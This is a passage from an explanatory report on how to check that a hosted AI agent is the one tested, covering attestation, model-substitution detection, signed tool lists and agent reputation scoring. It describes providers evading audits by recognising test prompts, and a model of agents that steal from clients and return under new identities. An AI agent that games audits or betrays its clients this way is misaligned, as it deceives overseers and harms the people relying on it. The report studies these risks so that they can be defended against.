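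*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's equivalent of TDX, explains that the design is meant to protect against untrustworthy software run by the cloud operator, but relies on the operator to guard the machine physically. Published physical attacks have broken such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, but Intel and AMD don't promise that it will.

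In October 2025, AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* that researchers had read protected data. AMD planned no fix because it considers physical attacks outside the product's scope. Intel took the same position on the same research in *TEE.fail* (2025). However, AMD released protective updates in December 2025 for a different physical attack, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while still calling that attack out of scope.

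A cloud operator may also be able to infer private data from traces such as timing, without opening the machine. *TDXRay* (2026) includes Intel's response to researchers who had inferred data this way. Intel said that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following its guidance, which makes whoever writes the test program responsible for the protection.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fully fixing the weakness behind two of the physical attacks requires new hardware, but guarded data centres offer better protection in the meantime. A valid signature alone doesn't show that the chip was in a guarded data centre. Intel says owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. A relying party could then accept reports only from machines that a trusted cloud company has identified as its own.

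A provider that hosts the test in its own building has a motive to forge the score and physical access to the machine. The auditor should therefore choose a cloud company with no stake in the result to host the test. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need this precaution, because its soundness doesn't depend on who owns the computer.

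## Checking that the agent in use is the one that was tested

A zero-knowledge proof or an attested report ties a score to the hash of one agent. Customers usually can't see the hash of the agent that answers them, and providers keep changing their products after a test, for example by swapping the model for a cheaper one, compressing its weights, adding a tool, or editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before each request). The score still holds for the tested agent, but customers may no longer be using that agent.

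### Swapped models and silent changes

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised or tested. It saves the provider money, because a smaller or compressed model needs less hardware while customers still pay the advertised price. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest provider can hide the swap by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and passing those to the advertised one.

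The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from, and 187 research papers that had used them. They checked eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. Of the 24 offerings, 11 matched a different model or version from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised one poorly. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11.

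A buyer needs to check performance as well as identity, because the right model can still score badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of three resellers, although the fingerprints matched the right model every time. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A substituted model can also score almost as well as the real one on some tests. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that scores nearly the same on graduate-level science questions (42.9% against 44.6%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%).

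Honest providers also serve altered models by mistake. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host Kimi K2, an open model. At some of them, the model's use of tools was only 61–72% similar to the reference version's, which could break an agent that depends on tools.

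Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. They monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. At the six providers with the most frequent changes, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined monitoring, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Their method detects changes but can't distinguish between changes to the model, the prompt and the hardware.

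### Re-running answers on a reference copy

If the provider has committed to its model, each answer can come with a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's report that contains the hash of the tested model. Both need the provider's cooperation. If the model's weights are public, a verifier can instead run its own copy and compare the outputs.

The two copies rarely agree exactly because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order varies between types of processor. In a language model the differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model writes when two are almost equally probable. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model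 received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far apart the copies are at each token:

1. The customer's request includes a random seed. The seed determines the random number that the provider adds to each candidate token's score before choosing the highest.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy in one pass, which is faster than writing the answer again.
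3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to its own scores and finds its preferred token. It then subtracts the score of the provider's token from the score of the preferred one.
4. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages all of them, and compares the average with a threshold.

If the verifier's best token scores 8.31 and the provider's token scores 8.29, the gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding. A gap of 3 would be hard to explain by rounding. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match the verifier's best token, so their gap is zero.

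To set the threshold, the verifier runs the correct model on several kinds of hardware and measures how much the average gap varies. It can then choose a threshold that, for example, only 1% of honest batches exceed. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 was easy to detect. A 300-token batch from the compressed model had a larger average gap than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. When only the model's working memory was compressed, to 8 bits, detection usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

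The verifier also has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one Qwen model, a popular software package produced gaps about as large as those from the compressed memory, even though it ran the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main honest group. Including it would have protected providers who use it but made small changes harder to detect.

The team also audited five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq and SiliconFlow were close to the versions they advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is worse.

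The audit used requests with no randomness, so the verifier didn't need to share a seed. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the correct model only for them. A verifier can avoid this by choosing which of customers' ordinary answers to check after they have been given, if the provider has recorded the seeds. For an agent, the verifier can replay the model's steps from the transcript, using the recorded tool results instead of running the tools again.

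### A test that needs only the interface

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model. Customers reach it through an API, which lets programs send requests and receive text. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a system prompt can make it give another name. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing did no better than guessing. An ordinary benchmark is too coarse to help, since compressing Llama 3 70B to 8 bits lowered its score on the MMLU exam only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

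Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the habits that models show when they choose at random. Asked to pick a number from a list, one model may favour 7 and another 3. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a source it trusts. For each question it calculates the chi-squared statistic,

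χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts assume that both sources choose each answer equally often.

Suppose the trusted model chose 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and 3 in the other 400, while the suspect chose 7 only 15 times out of 50. If the two were the same, the expected number would be about 29. The statistic comes to 17.7, and the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, the p-value, is about 0.00003. The auditor then combines the p-values of the five questions:

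T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and overall p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A p-value of ½ adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a lot, so a single revealing question can decide the result. The method raises any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. If one question had this minimum value and the other four had p = ½, T would be about 637 and the overall p-value 0.0005, far below the usual limit of 0.05.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four models whose costs they studied, the 250-request test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But that average includes 15 substitutions for every honest service, so the test could have raised false alarms in as many as 8% of audits of honest services. It is designed to allow false alarms in about 5%.

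The test can also flag a genuine model because its settings have changed. Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, led it to flag the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits, and larger changes led it to flag the genuine GPT-6 Sol every time. This is a drawback for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but a relying party also wants to know if the prompt has changed, because the capability test result applied to the whole agent, including its prompt.

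Substitution is harder to detect when the provider mixes answers from the real model and a substitute. Cai and colleagues examined an older test that compares whole passages of text. When a compressed model wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. In simulations, a method by Miao and colleagues estimated the share of substituted answers with a typical error of about six percentage points for an even mix and 250 requests. The estimate assumes that the provider mixes at random. A provider that recognises the five questions could send them all to the real model.

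Without a reference copy, an auditor could record the agent's answers to a set of secret questions on the day of the capability test. The auditor could later ask the same questions and compare the new answers with those of the agent that was tested, whatever model it contained.

Cheaper methods allow continuous monitoring for changes. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities the model gives the most likely tokens. Doing this every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's price, compared with $146 for the test on whole passages. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. A later method from the same group needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to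 the model is enough to change which one it outputs. The group tested this method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

### Hidden test tokens in private inference

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes building verification on private inference, which lets a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. In one form of private inference, two servers each receive a scrambled share of the prompt and compute the answer together. The proposed method adds three "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the answer. The servers can't tell which tokens are sentinels. The customer compares the model's raw scores at those positions with scores that a trusted party computed in advance.

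A tolerance is easy to set here because the customer sees the scores for the whole vocabulary rather than only the chosen token. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of extra training changed the scores by at least 471. The paper recommends a threshold of 15 to 20.

The method can miss a server that skips part of the work. If the server leaves out one random token of a 128-token prompt with three sentinels, it avoids all the sentinels 98% of the time, though it saves very little work. A second version of the method hides one of 100 signals in every ordinary token, and the customer can recover each signal from the output about 99% of the time. If the errors were independent, recovery would fail for at least one of 128 tokens in 72% of honest runs, so the customer would have to tolerate some failures and therefore some skipped work.

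The paper timed the second version on Llama 2 7B, against zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024:

| | Private inference with hidden tokens | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Producing 1 token | 22.1 seconds | 369.7 seconds |
| Producing 100 tokens | 2,260 seconds | 35,860 seconds |
| Checking 100 tokens | 18 seconds | 117 seconds |

The verification adds little overhead only for someone who already uses private inference. FlashProve has since reached 17 tokens a second for a single request to a larger model, several hundred times faster than the private method, although on newer hardware. The private method still has the advantage of hiding the customer's prompt, but it requires that the model's weights be public and that the two servers not collude.

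Private inference is getting faster. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes another two-server protocol that has verification built in and runs 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, the private system used for the times in the table. If that speedup carried over to the same test, a token would take about two seconds.

### A signed list of the model, tools and permissions

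None of these methods would reveal that the bug-fixing agent has gained a web browser. With a browser it could look up published fixes, so its score might rise while its ability stayed the same. It could also do damage that was not possible during the test.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that names the agent's model, version and provider and includes a hash of its tool list. Each entry gives the tool's name, version and permissions, and a hash of its code. Whenever the agent requests access, a gatekeeper hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If the two hashes differ, the gatekeeper refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. The basic version of this check takes about 97 microseconds.

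The certificate has gaps. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner can change how it works without changing the hash. The certificate also relies on the provider's word for the model's name and version, which the verifier has to check by replaying answers or with an enclave's report. Zhou leaves out the agent's memories and its users' preferences because they change constantly. This is sensible for controlling access, but an agent's memory can affect how well it works. For a capability claim, the signed list should also include the system prompt, the scaffold release, the memory at the start of the test, and the limits on time and money.

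### When a result should lapse

A list this detailed will change often, and a full test after every change would be too expensive. These rules seem reasonable for the bug-fixing agent:

| Change after the test | What should happen to the result |
|---|---|
| New model version or further training | It lapses until the agent passes a full test |
| New tool or wider permissions | It lapses, because the test didn't cover what the agent can now do |
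| New system prompt, scaffold release or compressed weights | Customers stop relying on it until the agent passes a small repeat test |
| New owner | The same, since an agent can keep its rating when someone sells it |
| New processors or serving software | It stands if outputs stay within the agreed tolerance |

A result also needs an expiry date, in case the provider doesn't report a change. Zhou's certificates have start and end dates, but the right period depends on how often the service changes. Chauvin and colleagues found six providers that changed most often. If changes came at random at the average rate for those six, an endpoint would have a 9% chance of changing at least once in 30 days and a 25% chance in 90. Not all of those changes would affect the score. But even if the agent doesn't change, its result becomes outdated, because new versions of Python and new libraries bring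 new kinds of bugs. For a hosted agent, a sensible limit seems to be 90 days with continuous monitoring and 30 days without it.

To renew a result, the verifier can first replay a random sample of the agent's recent answers. If all n of them pass, the share of answers that would fail is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n).

Zhou uses this bound for agents whose model a verifier can re-run. With α = 0.05, 59 clean replays limit the share to 5%.

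The auditor can use replays to check that the model is the same, but has to give the agent new work to check that it still performs well. The auditor could give it 50 fresh bugs and raise an alarm if it fixes 40 or fewer. Under the limits in the claim, this would cost at most $250 and take at most 25 hours of running time. If the true success rate were still 90%, the test would raise a false alarm about 2.5% of the time. It would catch a fall to 70% about 96% of the time, but a fall to 80% only 56% of the time.

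With monthly tests, an agent that stayed at 90% would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a full test before anyone withdraws the result. If the replays and the signed list show no change, the auditor can also pool the monthly results. A year of results covers 600 tasks, more than the 500 in the original test, and can reveal a smaller decline than a single month's results could. The auditor should send the bugs through an ordinary customer account, so that the provider can't give them special treatment.

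## Building a track record and scoring it

Retesting the bug-fixing agent every month costs money, but customers give it real bugs every day, and each result is further evidence of how well it works. A track record collects those results. If the record is complete, it shows how often the agent fails, which a single solved problem can't show.

For a stranger to rely on the record, each entry needs these parts:

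| Part of the entry | Example for the bug-fixing agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and type | The bug report, labelled "crash in a web application" | Buyers can't pick out jobs like their own |
| Difficulty and value | The client's estimate before the job: four hours of an engineer's time, $400 | A corrected typo counts as much as a week's work |
| Agent version | A hash of the signed list of model, scaffold and tools | An old version's results pass for the new one's |
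| Outcome | The maintainers accepted the change and didn't reverse it within 90 days | A fix that soon broke something counts as a success |
| Judge and method | Two maintainers who don't work for the provider read the change | Nobody can tell a careful review from a glance |
| Proof that the job took place | The client's signed and dated order, the payment, and a link to the accepted change | The provider can invent jobs |

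Public software projects make the last part easy, because the accepted change is recorded in a code history that the provider doesn't control. A private client would have to sign the entry.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. For each completed task, it would record success or failure, the time and computing used, whether the agent met its deadline and other limits, and how the client judged the quality. A client who accepts the work would also sign a receipt stating which agent completed the task, on what date, and to what specification.

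Receipts alone would leave out failures, because a client issues one only after accepting the work. It would be safer to have both sides sign an entry when the job starts and leave it open until someone records an outcome. The payment could serve the same purpose if the client put it in escrow, as Tomašev and colleagues want. A program would hold the money until the client or an agreed third party approved the work, so each job would leave a dated record before anyone knew the result.

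*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a similar design for marketplaces where agents sell software work. Each entry has seven fields: the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the method, the time, and any later disputes, reversals and penalties. The strength field, a valuable addition, ranks running the tests above an automatic scan of the code, and review by an expert who tries to break the result above both. There are no separate fields for difficulty, value or agent version, so a marketplace would have to add them.

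The record needs a field for later disputes because a bad fix can pass review and crash a server months later. Tomašev and colleagues would lower the agent's reputation for such an error even if the client could no longer get a refund.

### Records that outsiders judge

Forecasting tournaments produce some of the best records of AI agents' work. The platform Metaculus compares AI agents, or bots, with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, four professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

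Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, another of the platform's competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Those standings were not final, and de Neufville works with a company that enters an agent.

Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts go in, the bots' owners don't decide which forecasts were right, and wrong forecasts stay in the total. By contrast, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the claim, and the full Kalshi account history would be strong evidence, but readers have only the founder's word. They also don't know how many other $35 experiments the company ran.

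Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report real security flaws, have similar advantages. The software's owner decides whether a report is valid, and the payment gives the job a value that the agent's provider didn't choose. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) includes 40 bounties that paid between $10 and $30,485.

A bounty ranking that only counts accepted reports shows how much an agent found, but not how many false reports it sent. False reports matter because somebody has to read them. GitHub split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Outside judging is good evidence partly because reviewers put effort into it, and easily generated AI reports take up the time they have for that work.

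Client ratings are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) notes that many clients don't bother to rate and that negative ratings are especially hard to get. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) describes an eBay buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. Clients also judge different jobs by different standards, and some ratings may come from the provider under another name.

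### The Beta reputation score

A buyer who has to choose among hundreds of agents needs to reduce each record to a number. Jøsang and Ismail start from the assumption that a new agent's success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Each outcome then makes some rates more likely and others less. After r successes and s failures, the likelihood of each rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve in statistics, and its average is the reputation score:

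score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8. The same curve gives a lower bound, set here so that the agent's true success rate has a 5% chance of being below it.

| Record | Score | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| 7 successes in 8 jobs | 0.800 | 0.57 |
| 10 successes in 10 jobs | 0.917 | 0.76 |
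| 900 successes in 1,000 jobs | 0.899 | 0.88 |

The agent with ten jobs ranks above the one with a thousand by score, but below it by the lower bound. A cautious buyer should use the lower bound, because ten successes are weak evidence. They are also easy to produce by selection. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its provider could start ten copies under different names and expect about one of them to complete its first ten jobs without a failure.

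The bound assumes the jobs are independent. As with test tasks, 1,000 jobs for one client on one piece of software provide far less evidence than 1,000 jobs for different clients.

Jøsang and Ismail allow more valuable jobs to count for more. Suppose an agent succeeds at 100 jobs worth $10 each and fails at one worth $5,000. If every job counts once, the agent scores 101/103, or 0.98. If each $1,000 counts as one job, it has one success and five failures, and scores 2/8, or 0.25. The second score is a better warning to someone with a $5,000 job, but it depends on the choice of $1,000 as the unit and is mostly determined by one failure.

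A scoring system can also give older results less weight. Each time a new result arrives, the system multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight can never exceed that of ten jobs, so even an agent that never fails can't score above 0.917. With a low factor, the score reflects a decline sooner, but it no longer distinguishes a long good record from a short one.

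### Separate scores for separate work

An agent can be good at one kind of work and poor at a closely related kind. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested agents on their 40 bounties in 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%. The average, about 61%, is far from its success rate on either task.

AgentReputation therefore keeps a separate "card" for each type of task. Chishti and colleagues imagine a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, which automatic tests confirmed, and ten security jobs that only automatic scanners checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, which experts reviewed by hand. A single score would rank the first agent higher, but separate cards let the client look only at security work and give more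 weight to expert review, which puts the second agent ahead.

That seems the right choice between the two, but the evidence for the winner is thin. It succeeded in about 85% of 30 audits, so the lower bound on its success rate is only around 0.7. Chishti and colleagues present a design rather than a working system, and they leave open how to turn the strength of a check into a number.

Even within one type of work, an agent can raise its score by accepting only easy jobs. In this invented example, Agent B is better than Agent A at both easy and hard bugs:

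| | Easy bugs fixed | Hard bugs fixed | All bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 89.5% |
| Agent B | 98 of 100 (98%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 63.8% |

Agent A has by far the better overall rate because 90% of its jobs were easy. A buyer can correct for this by applying each agent's rates for easy and hard jobs to the buyer's own mix of work. If half the buyer's bugs are hard, A should fix 67.5% of all the bugs and B should fix 79%.

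Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill. An agent's record in legal translation would then be separate from its record in programming, but the agent could still pick the easiest translations. To prevent that, the client or the marketplace has to grade each job's difficulty before the agent accepts it, and the record has to list the jobs the agent turned down. A marketplace could also assign some jobs at random and calculate the score from those.

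### Free new identities

A track record can help predict how well an agent will do. It can also give the provider a reason to behave well, but only if a bad record is hard to escape.

Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to study how name changes affect cooperation. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. When nobody can change names, full cooperation is possible because everyone can refuse to cooperate with a player who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

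Players can still protect themselves by treating every newcomer badly for a while. A player who cheats and returns as a newcomer then gains 1 extra point in that round but loses 2 in the next, earning −1 instead of the 1 a trusted player earns. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, which for agents means low pay or small jobs until they have a record.

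An entry fee would also make new names expensive, but it would shut out honest participants who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick instead suggest a certificate that gives each person one name per marketplace without revealing who the person is. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the person or company responsible for the agent, since a provider can copy a program at will.

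Someone still has to check that each applicant is new. Without that check, it is hard to stop one party from running many identities and pretending they are independent, which are known as Sybil identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having similar resources.

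A provider can defeat the Beta score with Sybil identities. An agent that succeeded in five of ten real jobs scores 0.5. If its provider adds 90 successful jobs for fake clients, the score rises to 0.94 and the lower bound to about 0.90. The lower bound doesn't prevent this because it adjusts only for how little evidence there is, and assumes the evidence is true. Fake clients can also damage a rival by giving it genuine tasks and falsely reporting that it failed. Requiring proof of payment helps only a little, because a provider that pays itself through fake clients loses only the fees.

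Jøsang and Ismail's system gives less weight to ratings from clients with poor or short records of their own. This slows an attacker, but fake clients can build records by rating one another. The 2002 design also assumes that a marketplace has authenticated everyone and that nobody can change identity, but an open market of agents meets neither condition.

### When betrayal pays

Suppose a good reputation lets the bug-fixing agent earn $5 more per job than a newcomer, and each future job counts for 99% as much as the one before it. The reputation is then worth

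5 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.99² + 5 × 0.99³ + … = 5 × 0.99 / 0.01 = $495.

Cheating is profitable for the provider if doing it once gains more than $495 beyond the normal fee. A client who gives the agent access to a payment system with $2,000 in it therefore can't rely on reputation alone to deter cheating.

Free identities lower the limit further, because the provider loses the full $495 only if it never regains its reputation. If 20 jobs under a new name restore it, the provider loses only the extra earnings on those jobs, worth 495 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about $90.

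People exploited good reputations in this way long before AI agents. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, turn this problem into a mathematical model of AI agents that can abandon their identities. An agent's record has a score and a "maturity", which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both bring in more business, v. In each period the agent has two choices:

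- It works honestly, earns a fee of f × v, and decides how much effort to put into quality, which affects its future score.
- It steals a share θ of the business in its hands and starts again with almost no record.

Income in each later period counts for β times as much as in the one before. The common assumption is that a better reputation makes an agent more trustworthy, since it has more to lose. But it also has more to steal. If the record changes slowly and the agent has put down no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

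θ > f / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value, per unit of business, of earning honest fees forever. In the paper's baseline case, an agent can steal 70% of the business it handles and earns a fee of 6%. With β = 0.9, honest work is worth 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 from stealing. With β = 0.95, it is worth 1.2, so reputation encourages honesty.

The baseline also sets the cost of starting again at 5% of the largest possible business and gives a new identity 1% of that business. With β = 0.9, the formula implies that an agent cheats if its business is above about 45% of the maximum, so the most trusted agents would betray their clients. With β = 0.95, no agent cheats. β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so reputation works best for agents with steady work.

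Gatta and colleagues also solved the model on a computer for records that change faster, and found that the simple rule gradually becomes less accurate. In general, cheating was profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again from nothing than when it kept its old identity with a lower score. A marketplace should therefore not let a long history reduce the penalty for proven fraud. The 45% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the model treats all clients alike and leaves out chance in their ratings, and Gatta and colleagues have not yet fitted it to data from a real market.

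### Deposits and guarantees

A deposit that is forfeited for cheating gives the provider more to lose. In the $2,000 example, adding a $1,505 deposit to the $495 reputation would remove the gain if the client always detects the theft. If the client detects it only half the time, the deposit has to be $3,505, because the provider keeps both its deposit and its reputation when the theft goes undetected. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,505 for a week costs about $1.45, which is affordable for a $400 job but not for a $2 one.

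In Gatta and colleagues' baseline case with β = 0.9, a deposit of 10% of the agent's business is enough to stop every agent from cheating, if locking up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period. But deposits also make honest work less profitable. In the model, honest agents respond by putting in the same effort or less, so a marketplace should require only as large a deposit as it needs to deter fraud.

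Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to decide when the provider loses its deposit. In their scheme, the provider pays the deposit before the work starts, and the marketplace treats the work as successful unless the client objects within an agreed period. To object, the client must deposit a matching sum, which discourages frivolous complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents does.

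AgentReputation requires larger deposits from agents with little good evidence of their abilities, so newcomers can enter the market if they have money. It also lets the marketplace confiscate deposits for poor performance, which could punish honest agents heavily. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and loses $1,000 whenever it fails would lose an average of $100 per job. It seems better to reserve large deposits for fraud and cover ordinary failures with a smaller guarantee.

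A guarantee can also reveal what the provider knows about its own agent. Suppose the provider charges $20 per bug and promises the client $100 for every fix that fails. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the payouts average $10 per job. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, they average $40, and the provider loses money. A provider that expects a success rate below 80% can't afford to make this offer, unless it plans to disappear before paying. The money therefore has to be in escrow or come from an insurer. The reserve also has to be large enough to cover hundreds of failures at once, since one faulty update could cause that many.

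Clients can limit what an agent could gain by cheating, as well as raise the penalty. Tomašev and colleagues propose capping the value of transactions for agents with little trust and requiring oversight of them, then relaxing both as their reputation grows. This approach saves money on monitoring, but Gatta and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because the approach would remove the limits from the agents that have the most to steal. It would be safer to keep the amount an agent could steal below the combined value of its reputation and deposit.

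### A new model under an old name

When a provider replaces the model inside its agent, it usually keeps the agent's name and track record. The record then includes results from a model the agent no longer uses.

A forgetting factor lowers the score too slowly when a provider switches an agent to a worse model. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the agent has long succeeded at 95% of its jobs, so it scores 0.94. The provider then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds at only 70%. After 20 more jobs, the score will still be about 0.90.

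The record should therefore list each version's results separately. A buyer can still consider the old version's results, since the scaffold and the engineers may be the same, but should give them much less weight. If 900 successes in 1,000 jobs count as only nine successes in 10 jobs, the new version starts with a score of 0.83 and a lower bound of 0.64. Its own results soon outweigh the old ones. The provider's earlier updates are the best guide to how much weight the old results deserve. If success rates barely changed from one version to the next, the old results should count for more.

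Friedman and Resnick distinguish between reputation as a sign of skill and reputation as a motive for good behaviour. The success rate is a sign of skill and belongs to the agent's version. The history of fraud, disputes and unpaid guarantees is better evidence about the people in charge, so it should stay with the provider through every change of model. Keeping it with the provider also strengthens the motive for good behaviour. If a provider plans to retire an agent after ten more jobs, the agent's $5-a-job reputation is worth only about $47, but a company that will sell the next agent under the same name also risks losing future business.

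All this depends on knowing when the version changed. If clients can learn this only from the provider, they should compare recent results with older ones. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has about a 1.6% chance of failing four or more of its next 20 jobs, so four failures would justify asking the provider what it changed.

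## The ERC-8004 registries: a public reputation system for agents, measured

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard in which providers write their own registration files, shows how a public track record for agents works in practice. Anyone can register an agent, rate one or read the ratings, and no company runs the system. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis proposed the standard in August 2025, according to its first draft. The system went live on 29 January 2026.

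The standard has three registries, which are programs on the blockchain that keep public lists:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to the agent's registration file.
- The reputation registry records clients' ratings.
- The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could run the job again with its own money at stake, or verify a zero-knowledge proof or a report from a TEE.

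### One agent, from registration to rating

If the provider of the bug-fixing agent used the system, it would work like this:

1. The provider pays a small fee, and the identity registry issues the next free number. The number is a token that the provider can sell, and the agent's ratings go with it.
2. The provider publishes a registration file and enters its address in the registry. It can do this later, or never.
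3. A client finds the agent, sends it a bug and pays. The registries play no part in this step.
4. The client submits a rating, which consists of a number and up to two tags that describe what the number measures, such as "successRate". It can add a link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment.
5. The registry rejects the rating if it comes from the account of the agent's owner or operator. Anyone else can rate the agent without having used it. The client can later mark the rating as revoked, and anyone can attach a reply, but nobody can delete it.
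6. A buyer gives the registry a list of clients whose opinions it wants and gets back the average of their ratings.

Earlier drafts required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, which would have kept strangers from attacking a rival's score. But a provider could have refused permission to clients who seemed likely to complain and granted it to fake clients of its own, so dropping the rule seems reasonable.

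Real ratings can be uninformative. On 6 February 2026, agent 9382 on Ethereum received two ratings of 100 less than four minutes apart, and neither comment mentions a job. One rating, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a blockchain company's public explorer, praises the agent as "gas-efficient", but its comment is about how ERC-8004 helps organisations make transparent decisions. The other, also on Quicknode, is for "privacy", and its comment recommends audited versions of ERC-8004. Quicknode's records show that agent 1380 on Base, another blockchain, had received a 100 with the same comment, word for word, a day earlier.

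### More than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings

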